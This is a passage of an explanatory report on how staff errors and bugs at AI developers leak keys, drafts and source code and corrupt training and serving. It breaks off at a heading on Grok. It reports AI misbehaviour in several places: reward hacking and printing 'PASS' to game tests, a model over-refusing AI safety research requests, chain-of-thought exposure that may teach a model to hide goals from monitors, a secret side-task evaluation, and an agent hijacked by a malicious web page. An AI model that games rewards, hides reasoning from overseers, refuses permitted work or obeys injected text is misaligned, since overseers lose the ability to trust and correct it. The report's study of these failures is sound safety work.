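Safety engineers use human reliability analysis to estimate how often people err. They identify possible errors, model how each could lead to an accident, and assign each error a probability. *Quantifying Human Error Probability (HEP)* defines a human error probability as the probability that an error will occur when someone performs a given task. A common source of these probabilities is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out in the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. Analysts break a task into steps, look up a probability for each in THERP's tables, and adjust it for conditions such as stress.

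HEART, which the British engineer Jerry Williams proposed in 1986, is quicker to use. The analyst chooses the generic type of task that fits best and starts from its published probability. Three of these types are relevant to ordinary technical work:

| Type of task in HEART | Error probability | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, highly practised, rapid, needing little skill | 0.02 | 0.007 to 0.045 |
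| Changing the state of a system by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 | 0.0008 to 0.007 |
| Completely familiar and well designed, done by a motivated and experienced person with time to correct errors | 0.0004 | 0.00008 to 0.009 |

The analyst then multiplies the probability to account for bad conditions. A severe shortage of time, for example, can multiply it by up to 11. If the analyst judges that 40% of this effect applies, the multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5. The probability of an error in changing the state of a system rises from 0.003 to 0.015, or about one in 67.

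These numbers are rough. The range for the most reliable task in the table spans a factor of more than 100. Good data on errors are scarce, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) studied in the early 1980s whether experts' judgement could supply the missing estimates. Rasmussen complained in 1983 that reliability engineers had made several premature attempts to quantify human performance because they badly needed predictions. The 40% in the example above is also a judgement, and another analyst could reasonably choose 20% or 60%.

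Even a very low error rate produces many errors in a large organisation. Staff at an AI company make changes that could do harm if they went wrong, such as granting a permission or altering a training script. If 2,000 staff each made five such changes a day, they would make 2.5 million in a year of 250 working days. If they got one in 10,000 wrong, the company would have 250 errors a year, or an average of one every working day.

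Individual employees would still look very reliable. Each makes 1,250 changes a year and a consequential error about once in eight years. In any given year, about 88% of them make none. A manager who looked at one person's record would rightly see little reason to worry about that person.

There are far fewer opportunities for malicious acts than for errors, because someone first has to decide to betray the company. Even if one employee in 1,000 did so each year, which would be alarming, a company of 2,000 would have two betrayals and 250 errors. Betrayals would be as common as errors only if one employee in eight betrayed the company every year.

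The number of staff, the number of changes, the error rate and the rate of betrayal are all assumptions. The error rate matters most and is the hardest to defend. The lowest value in the HEART table is four times the one in 10,000 assumed here, and would give 1,000 errors a year. But the table describes industrial tasks, and automated tests catch many software errors before they take effect. Even at a rate of one in 100,000, there would be 25 errors a year, compared with two betrayals.

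The gap in the example is much larger than the two-to-one ratio in the incident data, but that ratio covers only recorded incidents. If one in 50 of the 250 errors did enough harm for someone to record it, there would be five recorded errors a year, compared with two betrayals. The calculation also counts every error equally, so it doesn't measure how much harm errors do compared with malice.

### Is "human error" a useful explanation?

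Some safety researchers object to the term "human error". People usually apply it after something has gone wrong, when they know which action mattered and what the right choice was, but the person who acted knew neither at the time. An engineer who bypasses a slow approval to fix an urgent fault may get praise for initiative if the fix works and blame for recklessness if it doesn't, although her decision was the same.

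In *Operating at the Sharp End*, Cook and Woods observe that most people use "human error" to mean one category of potential causes of a bad outcome. They argue that one also has to examine how managers, designers and suppliers shape what practitioners do. The label can lead to the wrong remedy. According to *Perspectives on Human Error*, people who see an erratic individual as the cause call for removing that person, retraining others, urging everyone to try harder, or adding more rules and automation.

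Sidney Dekker makes a similar criticism in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* (2006), which Kelly and Boring summarise. He contrasts an old view, that unreliable people cause accidents, with a new view, that human error is a symptom of deeper problems. On the new view, people do their best to reconcile safety with other goals, and investigators who find an error should go on to look for the problems behind it.

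Reason largely agrees with this criticism. His 2000 article describes errors as "consequences rather than causes" and recommends changing the conditions in which people work. The criticism therefore applies more to how organisations use his categories than to his own view. It also weakens the trusted-insider argument, since it implies that ordinary working conditions can lead good people to do harmful things.

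The objection is a more serious problem for the arithmetic. An error rate requires a standard of correct performance set before the outcome is known. A plant operator who closes the wrong valve has clearly failed to meet such a standard, but a researcher who chooses which permissions to give a new kind of AI system may have none to follow, so it is unclear what would count as one error in 10,000. The example of 250 errors applies best to routine changes, such as settings and file permissions, and much less well to research decisions.

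Critics have called the Swiss cheese model too simple and too general. Larouzee and Le Coze defend it, citing its systemic foundations and its long use in high-risk industries. Long use shows that practitioners find the model helpful, but doesn't prove that the model prevents accidents. The model is hard to refute because an investigator can nearly always describe a failure as a hole in some defence.

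These findings may not transfer well from control rooms to software. Nuclear plant operators perform a fairly stable set of tasks with written procedures, while engineers at an AI company may change their tools every few weeks. Software errors are in some ways easier to catch and reverse, because engineers can test a change in advance and often undo it. But one wrong setting can affect thousands of machines within seconds, and nobody can undo the publication of a secret. Rasmussen himself wanted separate models for defined categories of work rather than one global model of human performance, which is a good reason not to apply nuclear error probabilities to software engineers without new data. The psychological categories are more likely to apply, because people get distracted and forget things in any workplace.

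*Understanding factors that influence unintentional insider threat* (Khan, Houghton and Sharples, 2021) describes a framework by Liginlal and colleagues that uses Reason's classification to analyse privacy breaches. Liginlal and colleagues recommend avoiding errors through training, intercepting them with better displays and alarms, and correcting them through investigations that don't blame individuals.

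Khan and colleagues interviewed ten people who had sent sensitive information to the wrong recipient or clicked a malicious link. They used an interview technique normally used to study the decisions of experts such as pilots and surgeons, because they regard these breaches as events that occur during otherwise expert work. The themes they identified included features of the task and the organisation as well as people's decisions. This fits Reason's account, but interviews with ten volunteers can't show how common each cause is. Some of the breaches also happened in people's private lives, and those that began with a malicious link can involve compromised insiders rather than unaided errors.

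*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a similar analysis for AI systems that act autonomously. It uses methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields to trace incidents to three kinds of factors. System factors come from an agent's training and design. Contextual factors include its instructions, its tools and the information it encounters. Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. For example, if malicious text on a web page tricks an agent into sending private data to a stranger, investigators should ask why the software didn't filter the text and why the agent could visit that page, as well as why the agent obeyed.

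It is unclear whether an AI agent's cognitive errors closely resemble human slips and lapses, which depend on habit and limited attention. The idea of latent conditions applies more directly. Ezell and colleagues include excessive access to tools among the contextual factors, and a person often grants that access. An engineer who gives an agent broad permissions to save time may see no ill effects for months, until the agent misunderstands an instruction and its permissions allow it to do real damage.

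## How do staff mistakes expose unreleased models and source code?

Staff at AI developers have published keys that let strangers use a private model, and files that the company meant to keep private. Either can result from a single slip or lapse if a latent condition is already in place. Leaked keys matter most for the trusted-insider argument, because its first premise is that only staff can reach the model. Once a working key is on a public website, anyone who finds it can reach the model too, however carefully the company screened the person who put it there.

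### How a key becomes public

An API (application programming interface) lets one program use another. An API key is a kind of access token, so it works for whoever holds it. A program needs its key stored somewhere, and the quickest place to put it is in the code itself.

Suppose an engineer writes a script that compares an unreleased model with its predecessor. She pastes in her key to test the script, meaning to take it out later. A week later she uploads the script to GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, so that a colleague can use it. If she forgot about the key, that was a lapse. If she clicked on her public repository (a project folder with a record of every change) instead of the private one by mistake, that was a slip. If she knew that the company forbids keys in code, pasting it in was a violation, even though she meant it to be temporary.

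Keys leak through other files too. Many programmers keep them in a separate settings file, which is good practice, but the keys are exposed if somebody uploads the whole folder. A notebook, a document that contains both code and its results, can save a key that the programmer typed into the code or printed in the results. Someone who compiles a dataset from logs or old code can include keys without seeing them. The *Exposure Report*, a 2025 survey by the cloud security company Wiz, describes keys belonging to LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, in program files, notebooks and settings files.

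Official instructions sometimes lead people into mistakes. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that setup guides for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, often show keys written directly in a configuration file. GitGuardian found 24,008 different "secrets" (keys, passwords and similar credentials) in such files on public GitHub in 2025, and 2,117 of them worked. A user who copies the guide's example and then uploads the file has made a rule-based mistake, with the guide as its latent condition.

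A key's permissions determine what a stranger can do with it. A key to a language model lets its holder send requests and read the answers at the owner's expense and under the owner's name, but it normally doesn't let them download the model's weights. Other credentials allow more. One of LangChain's keys had permission to manage the company's account on its own monitoring platform. A database password may let an intruder read or change the data, and a token for a company's build system may let them tamper with software before its release.

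Even after the file is deleted, the key works until someone revokes it with the service, because the service checks each request against its own list of valid keys. Deleting the file also leaves copies of the key behind. GitHub stores earlier versions of a file, other users may have copied the repository, and Wiz found secrets in copies that their owners had already deleted.

Revoking a key takes effort because every program that relies on it stops working. GitGuardian analysed data that malware had collected from 6,943 computers and found that each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Whoever revokes a key has to find and update all of these, along with any copies that colleagues or suppliers use. Leaving the key active causes no immediate disruption, and many teams apparently do that. More than 64% of the secrets that GitGuardian had confirmed as working in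 2022 still worked when it retested them in January 2026.

### The xAI keys

In early 2025, a technical staff member at xAI, which develops the Grok models, posted a working key in a GitHub repository. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a computer security news site, reported the case on 1 May. GitGuardian, which constantly scans GitHub, found that the key gave access to at least 60 models that were private or fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose). Some were unreleased or development versions of Grok, and others appeared to have been trained on internal data from SpaceX and Tesla, two of Elon Musk's other companies.

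GitGuardian's automated alert reached the employee on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, 59 days later, and GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. The team told GitGuardian to use xAI's bug-reporting programme, but the repository disappeared from GitHub within hours.

Neither xAI nor the employee explained what had happened. The upload was most likely a slip or a lapse, since nobody has an obvious reason to publish their own key. The two months that followed are harder to excuse. They involved negligence if the employee saw the warning and ignored it, or another lapse if the employee missed it among other emails. Either way, xAI depended on the employee to correct the error, because GitGuardian's free alerts go to whoever uploaded the file. xAI's own monitoring apparently didn't detect the key in that time.

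KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported a second leak on 14 July. The day before, Marko Elez had uploaded a script called "agent.py" that contained an xAI key. Elez worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a US government body that Musk had helped to set up, and had previously worked for several of Musk's companies. The key gave access to at least 52 models, the newest only four days old, though it is unclear how many were unreleased. GitGuardian flagged this key too. Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys, who had also publicised the first leak, emailed Elez, and the repository soon disappeared. But the key still worked when the article was published.

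Elez's error looks like the same slip or lapse, followed by a mistake if he believed that deleting the repository was enough. It's less clear whether he was an xAI insider in the sense used here, since he worked for the government and the article doesn't explain how he came to have the key. (It also calls the person behind the first leak a DOGE employee, which contradicts the site's own report in May.)

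Caturegli said that a single leak is a mistake but that repeated leaks point to "deeper negligence and a broken security culture". Two leaks are thin evidence about a culture, but they do point to a more specific latent condition, which is that a single key opened more than 50 models. If this was the only kind of key available, an employee who needed one model for a script had to use a key that would expose all of them if it leaked. For security, both keys should also have expired long before they did.

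No misuse of either key has come to light, and Caturegli saw no indication that the first one gave access to government or user data. The published findings show only that someone holding a key could query the models. GitGuardian's marketing chief, Carole Winqwist, went well beyond this when she warned that an attacker could use such access to alter a model or plant code in the company's software. Even so, one employee's upload left dozens of private models open to strangers for two months, and xAI's screening of that employee had no bearing on the mistake.

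### How common leaked keys are

GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub uploads in 2025, 34% more than in the previous year. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, an increase of 81%. The company scans uploads for strings that match the format of known keys, uses machine learning to recognise passwords and other secrets without a standard format, and filters out harmless strings that look like secrets. It excludes repositories with abnormally high leak rates so that they don't distort the totals.

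GitGuardian sells software that detects leaked secrets, so it benefits from large numbers. Some of the growth may also reflect better detection, because the company added 105 detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services, though it rescanned older data with its improved filter to keep the years comparable. More importantly, most of these keys presumably belong to customers of AI services, such as a student who has paid for access to a chatbot model. Leaking one may run up a bill for the student, but it doesn't expose anything unreleased.

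Wiz surveyed the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies, and found verified leaked secrets at 65% of those with a presence on GitHub, or about 30 companies. Its researchers looked in places that ordinary scanners often miss, including deleted copies of repositories, logs of automated jobs, and the personal accounts of people who seemed to work for the companies. One company with a leak had no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub, so a search of its official pages would have missed the leak.

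Wiz also sells security products, and it expected from the start to find a leak at any AI company with a large enough presence on GitHub. A company counts towards the 65% if it has leaked a single working secret, whether it gives access to a test account or a store of unreleased models. The list also includes companies that build applications on other firms' models, and leaves out public companies such as Google and Meta. The survey therefore shows that leaks of some kind are common at AI companies, including well-funded ones, but it doesn't show how many frontier developers have leaked access to a model.

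A rough calculation suggests that even good engineers will leak secrets. GitGuardian's totals work out at about 15 secrets per 1,000 public uploads. Suppose engineers at an AI company leak only one per 1,000. If 500 of them each make 50 public uploads a year, the company leaks 25 secrets annually. Some of those will have expired or will open only a test account, but the company needs to find out quickly which ones matter.

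Coding agents have added to the volume of code and perhaps to the leak rate. GitGuardian reports that uploads written with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2% in 2025, about twice the overall average. But its monthly figures peak at 31 secrets per 1,000 uploads (3.1%) in August and fall to 13 by December, about the same as for people working alone. A yearly average can't be higher than the worst month, so the 3.2% looks too high, especially as people used the tool most late in the year. GitGuardian also points out that a person still decides what to upload and can ignore an agent's warning.

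GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones, and it attributes the difference to developers who assume that a private space is safe. This resembles the trusted-insider argument, since a key in a file seems harmless when everyone with access is a colleague. More than a quarter of the internal incidents it recorded began outside code, in chat, ticketing and documentation tools, where people paste keys to solve an urgent problem. GitGuardian rated 57% of those incidents critical, compared with 44% of those that began in code.

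Keys saved in a private space can leak when someone else leaves that space open. GitGuardian's researchers searched the internet for companies' own code servers and software stores that lacked a login, and found about 80,000 secrets in them, of which roughly 10,000 worked. This kind of leak takes two errors, often by people who have never met. An engineer saves a key where only colleagues should see it, and months later an administrator sets up the server wrongly. About 18% of the software stores became inaccessible within weeks of the scan, but in several cases the keys in them still worked.

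Fast detection helps only if someone responds. Wiz reports that almost half of its warnings to companies failed to reach anyone or got no reply. GitGuardian and Google emailed 600 organisations whose cryptographic keys had leaked, and fewer than 10% responded. xAI's two-month delay is therefore not unusual.

### The exposed draft about Claude Mythos

Anthropic accidentally exposed unpublished files in March 2026. Nolan explains that the company kept everything for its website, published or not, in a central store that required no login and made uploads public by default.

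Many of the close to 3,000 exposed files were logos, banners and images left over from old blog posts, which nobody had any reason to hide, so the total isn't a count of staff errors. A few files were clearly not meant for the public, including an image whose title referred to an employee's parental leave and a PDF describing an invitation-only retreat for European chief executives at a country house in England.

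The most important file was a draft blog post about an unreleased model. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the draft named the model Claude Mythos and also used the name Capybara, for a new tier above the company's Opus models. The draft described Mythos as far ahead of any other model at hacking and warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit software flaws faster than defenders could fix them. It also set out a plan to offer Mythos first to organisations that would use it to strengthen their software. After the leak, Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model with early-access customers.

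Cybersecurity professionals who reviewed the files for Fortune thought the company had forgotten to restrict them, which would be a lapse. If an employee didn't know that files were public by default, the error would be a mistake. The public default was a particularly bad latent condition because someone who forgot to mark a draft private would see nothing different on their screen. If files had been private by default, forgetting to make an image public would have left it missing from a web page, and somebody would soon have noticed.

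Outsiders found the exposed documents, but accounts differ on who. Nolan credits Roy Paz of the security firm LayerX and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge with finding them separately, while Quartz credits Nolan and describes the two researchers as reviewers. Fortune told Anthropic on Thursday 26 March, and the company closed public access the same day. It is unclear how long the files had been open before that, or who else had read them.

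Anthropic said its AI tools had nothing to do with the error, but such tools may have made errors like this easier to find. Nolan notes that coding agents can write programs that search whole collections of files and spot patterns in their names. A forgotten draft that might have gone unnoticed for years is now more likely to be found.

### The source code of Claude Code

Four days after the Mythos story, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. The company distributes the tool through npm, a public registry where developers download software. Users normally get a compressed version of the code that computers can run but people struggle to read. Version 2.1.88 also included a source map, a file that links the compressed code to the original so programmers can trace faults. NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* (2026) reports that the 60-megabyte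 file allowed anyone to reconstruct 1,906 source files. Nolan's *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (2026) puts the total at around 500,000 lines.

This time discovery took less than a day. Registry records reproduced in *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* (2026) show that Anthropic published the version at 22:36 UTC on 30 March. Security researcher Chaofan Shou found the file on 31 March and posted about it on X. Within hours people had copied the code to multiple GitHub repositories, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). The next version came out about 25 hours after the faulty one, too late to contain the leak.

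Anthropic called the incident "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, gave a more useful explanation. He said that the release process included a manual step that Anthropic should have automated better, and that such failures are never an individual's fault but come from the process, the culture or the infrastructure, according to ITPro's *‘There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated’*. His explanation is close to Reason's view, and it identifies both the error (a slip or lapse in a routine release) and the latent condition (a step that relied on somebody's attention every time).

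Paz, who had also reviewed the Mythos files, suspected instead that someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic told Fortune that nobody had bypassed them. If the company is right, its staff followed the normal process, or tried to, and still released half a million lines of source code. That would be worse news than a shortcut for anyone who relies on trusted staff, because more discipline wouldn't have prevented the leak.

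An early version of Claude Code had already exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025, and Anthropic withdrew that version and took the public code down. NDTV reports that the company fixed that exposure but that the problem came back in version 2.1.88. Evidently, either the fix did not remove the underlying cause or a later change to the release process reintroduced it.

People hurrying to undo an embarrassing mistake are more likely to make another, and Anthropic did so while cleaning up the leak. It sent GitHub a copyright notice to get the leaked code removed, and GitHub took down about 8,100 repositories. TechCrunch's *Anthropic took down thousands of GitHub repos* (2026) reports that these included legitimate copies of code Anthropic had published, which the company said it had not meant to remove. Anthropic then narrowed the request to one repository and 96 copies, according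 to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*.

Other technology companies have made similar errors. In late 2025 Apple released a redesigned App Store website with its debugging files still active, so anyone with a browser could read the site's internal code. In 2018 a file on Apple's website listed the names of new iPhones a few hours before their launch. Nolan also mentions publicly accessible Google documents and misconfigured outside servers that exposed data from Tesla vehicles. None of these errors involved a frontier model, but they make it hard to argue that Anthropic's staff were unusually careless.

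### What outsiders gained

The cases differ in what an outsider could do afterwards and in how much of it the developer could undo.

| What became public | Case | What a finder could do | What the developer could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of models | xAI keys | Send requests to at least 52 models with one key and 60 with the other | End the access by revoking the key |
| Information about a model | Mythos draft | Learn the model's name, strengths and launch plan | Close the store, though readers keep what they learned |
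| Source code | Claude Code | Copy the tool's design or look for weaknesses | Change the product, so that the copies go out of date |
| Model weights | None of these | Run the model on their own computers without the developer's monitoring | Very little once copies have spread |

The draft gave nobody the ability to use Mythos. It cost Anthropic control over the timing of its announcement, and it may have told would-be thieves that the company had something worth stealing. (Outsiders did gain unauthorised access to Mythos itself in April 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, but that is a different kind of incident from an employee publishing a draft.)

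The source code was probably a larger loss. Much of what makes Claude Code useful comes from its "harness", the software around the model that guides its use of other tools and sets some of its limits. Competitors could study the harness, and Paz thought details of internal systems might help sophisticated attackers get around safeguards. But every customer already had the compressed version of the program, so a determined rival could have worked out part of it anyway. Anthropic says no customer data or credentials leaked.

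The xAI keys got less attention than either of Anthropic's leaks, but they are more serious for the trusted-insider argument because they let strangers use private models, which the argument assumes will not happen. Those models were modest by the standards of late 2026, although a key to a much more capable internal model could leak in the same way. If the service accepted requests from outside the company's network, as xAI's did, whoever found the key could use that model, even if it had fewer safeguards than the public version.

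None of these errors released the weights of a frontier model. Nolan states that the Claude Code leak did not expose Claude's weights. Wiz describes the nearest case, at a company on the Forbes list that did not give permission to be named. Someone there had leaked a token for Hugging Face, a website where companies store and share models, that gave access to about 1,000 private models. Such a token can allow its holder to download weights as well as use the models. Employees of the same company had also leaked keys that exposed training data for many private models. Wiz does not report any misuse, and it's unclear whether any of the models was near the frontier.

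The weights of a frontier model can take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, so they are unlikely to end up in a software package by accident the way a 60-megabyte source map did. But a token that gives access to the stored weights is only a line of text, and employees often leak lines of text. Size therefore does little to protect weights that a developer stores behind a single long-lived token.

None of these cases involved model weights, but weights may still have leaked elsewhere. Outsiders discovered all of these cases. A company that found its own weights exposed would have little reason to announce it, and a thief who found them first would have even less reason to do so.

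## What harm do engineering bugs in training and serving do?

Most of the bugs that AI developers have disclosed made a model less useful or the evidence about it less reliable, and did little real-world damage. The clearest exception is the faulty update after which the chatbot Grok publicly praised Hitler. Unlike a leaked key, which gives strangers access to a model that works as intended, a bug changes how the model behaves, including for the trusted staff who use it before release. The programmer responsible usually breaks no rule and wants the code to work, so most of these incidents are accidental rather than negligent.

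### Where a bug can enter

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a short program or another AI model. After training, the developer "serves" the model, or runs it for users. Serving requires standing instructions (the system prompt), a way to route each request to a suitable server, and software that turns the model's calculations into words.

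| Where the bug is | Example | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Reward code | A test passes any program that prints "PASS" | The model learns to print the word instead of solving the task |
| Training data | Someone swaps the columns for better and worse answers | The model learns to prefer bad answers |
| What the grader receives | The grader gets the model's reasoning as well as its answer | The model learns to write reasoning that scores well |
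| System prompt | An old instruction stays in the file | The model follows it in every conversation |
| Routing | Short questions go to servers set up for long documents | Some users get worse answers |
| Serving software | A calculation drops the most probable next word | The model writes a less suitable word |

Undoing a faulty change to the system prompt, routing or serving software restores the model's old behaviour, because these errors don't change its weights. Errors in training do change the weights, so their effects remain after someone corrects the code.

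Small errors in training data are common. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) calls flipped preferences "ubiquitous" in the human ratings that developers collect. Random errors mostly weaken what the model learns. If one label in ten is wrong at random, the correct labels still outnumber the wrong ones by nine to one. Errors that all point the same way are much worse. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports an experiment on a reward model, which predicts the answers people would prefer. Further training on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from a single domain also reversed the model's preferences in seven other domains. The experiment used harmful data deliberately, so it indicates what accidentally swapping the "preferred" and "rejected" columns could do, but not how often that happens.

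Training data can also cause a model to behave badly when each example is fine on its own. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, describes an imbalance between datasets on agent safety that led the model to refuse too many requests for help with AI safety research because of their style. Reviewing the examples one at a time would probably not have revealed the problem.

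Anthropic checks its training tasks for faulty scoring. It fixed many faults before training Mythos Preview but did not catch every one in time. It also monitors training for reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. When staff tested a key component of this monitoring on realistic examples, it reliably caught about 90% of the hacks. It missed, for example, a wrong answer stated so confidently that the grader accepted it.

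### The sign error of 2019

The best-known training bug reversed the goal of a whole run. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe it in a short passage near the end. They worked at OpenAI and were training a version of GPT-2, a small model by today's standards, to continue passages from books in a positive tone. Paid labellers compared four continuations at a time and picked the best, and the researchers trained a reward model on these choices. They then trained the language model to maximise

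R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for a piece of text, π is the probability the model in training gives that text, and ρ is the probability the original model gave it. The second term, the KL penalty, lowers the model's total reward when the model drifts from ordinary English. The constant β sets the size of the penalty.

Then somebody reorganised the code and accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. Maximising −R would normally produce gibberish, because −R equals −r + β log(π/ρ), which rewards the model for drifting from ρ. But the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the two reversals presumably cancelled out for that term. This left −r − β log(π/ρ), which trained the model to write fluent English that would get the lowest possible ratings.

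The labellers were told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The labellers' ratings were accurate, but they steered the model towards the text the labellers rated lowest.

The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished. The labellers had no way to stop the run. Ziegler and colleagues suggested a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a worker on an assembly line stop production. In James Reason's terms, the flipped sign was probably a slip, and the labellers' inability to stop the run was a latent condition.

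The only harm was apparently one wasted training run. Anyone who read a few lines of the output would have seen that it was wrong. If the bug had made the model slightly ruder, or had reversed the reward for one type of passage in 50, the team might have taken much longer to find it.

### Graders that received the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it, or have programs read it, to catch a model that is planning to misbehave. Suppose a model writes, "I can't fix this fault, so I'll delete the test that reveals it." A grader that sees this reasoning during training may mark it down, and the model can then learn either to leave the test alone or to delete it without saying so. Developers who want to rely on the reasoning therefore try to keep it away from graders.

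In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its published evaluation of Claude Opus 4.5, clarifying that it still had not trained on the chain of thought. Four months later the company disclosed that a technical error had exposed the model's chain of thought to reward code in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. Those episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

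Anthropic had made a similar error before. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes an error that exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood also mentions that graders had access to the reasoning of the older Opus 4, apparently because staff had not decided whether to avoid this.

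In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for seeming to have avoided the problem, but OpenAI then found that it hadn't. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI built a system that automatically detects this kind of training and ran it on past training runs. This revealed that graders had access to the reasoning in several recent models, including in 1.5% of the trajectories (recorded attempts at a task) for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Researchers who study the subject closely had not inferred this from how OpenAI's models behaved.

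Nobody knows how much harm these errors did to monitoring. Anthropic considers it plausible that its error affected Mythos Preview's ability to reason out of sight or keep secrets. In an evaluation where the model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of the attempts with long chains of thought, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. But Mythos Preview is much more capable than those models, and its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.6, was trained with the same error, so the increase may well have another cause.

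OpenAI found that the graders' access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores. A general measure of how well monitors can use the reasoning also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on that measure, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI that a substantial effect is unlikely, and judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern.

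The remaining concern is rare behaviour. Suppose the model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers its score each time. That is 15 trajectories per million (the review gives ten times as many, apparently because of an arithmetic error). In a very long training run, this might teach the model to stop mentioning the goal, while the general measure stayed the same. The reviewer puts the chance of something like this at perhaps 3%. If it happened, the model would still have the goal, but OpenAI would have lost its best evidence of it.

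Redwood argues that checking 100 random samples would probably have exposed Anthropic's larger error, as long as the person checking knew what to look for. If that error affects 8% of episodes, 100 random samples will almost certainly include at least one affected episode (1 − 0.92^100, or more than 99.9%). The chance is 78% for OpenAI's 1.5% and only about 1% for the 0.01% error. An automated test could cover far more cases by changing only the reasoning and checking whether the score changes.

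Redwood thinks a reasonably reliable process would have taken one person a couple of weeks. It suspects, though it says it is speculating, that the error happened because many teams built training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them for it. If so, giving one engineer that responsibility would have helped more than hiring more careful engineers.

### Bugs that reached users

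Serving bugs are easier to reverse, but they can last for weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why some Claude users had been getting worse answers since August.

| Bug | What went wrong | Period in 2025 | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for very long ones | 5 August to mid-September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
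| Faulty server setting | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 25 August to 2 September | Not published |
| Fault in word selection | The most probable next word sometimes disappeared | Late August to 12 September | Not published |

The routing error began small and grew when staff made a routine change to how they spread traffic between servers. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some were affected much more than others, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

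The fault in word selection appeared after a repair. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the most probable word sometimes vanished, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. It was a knowledge-based mistake by people who understood the system well. The deeper fault was hard to diagnose because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

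Anthropic's tests, spot checks and trial releases to small groups all failed to catch the bugs. Its evaluations were too noisy, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated error and still completes the task. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The symptoms differed between platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation.

A similar episode followed in the spring of 2026. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced complaints about its coding agent to three changes:

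- On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning, because long pauses made the program look frozen. Users preferred better answers, and it reversed the decision on 7 April. The code worked as planned, so in Reason's terms this was a mistake.
- On 26 March it released a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working but increasingly lacked any record of why. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
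- On 16 April it told the model to keep text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had revealed no problem. A broader set of tests then included one with a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The bug that cleared the reasoning got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and the staff's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments helped hide it. InfoQ (2026) reports that staff were using different builds from the public, and Anthropic has since promised that more staff will use the public build. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code with its full context, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

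Users found these problems before the company understood them. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 of her session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her claims, though the symptoms match closely. Anthropic says users' reports allowed it to identify and fix the problems.

An unreleased model has no public users to report faults. Suppose a bug causes a visible fault in one request in 100,000. A service with ten million requests a day would produce about 100 faults daily, and some users would complain. Inside a company that makes 20,000 requests a day, the fault would appear about once every five days, and the employee who saw it would probably retry the request without reporting it.

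### Grok's instructions

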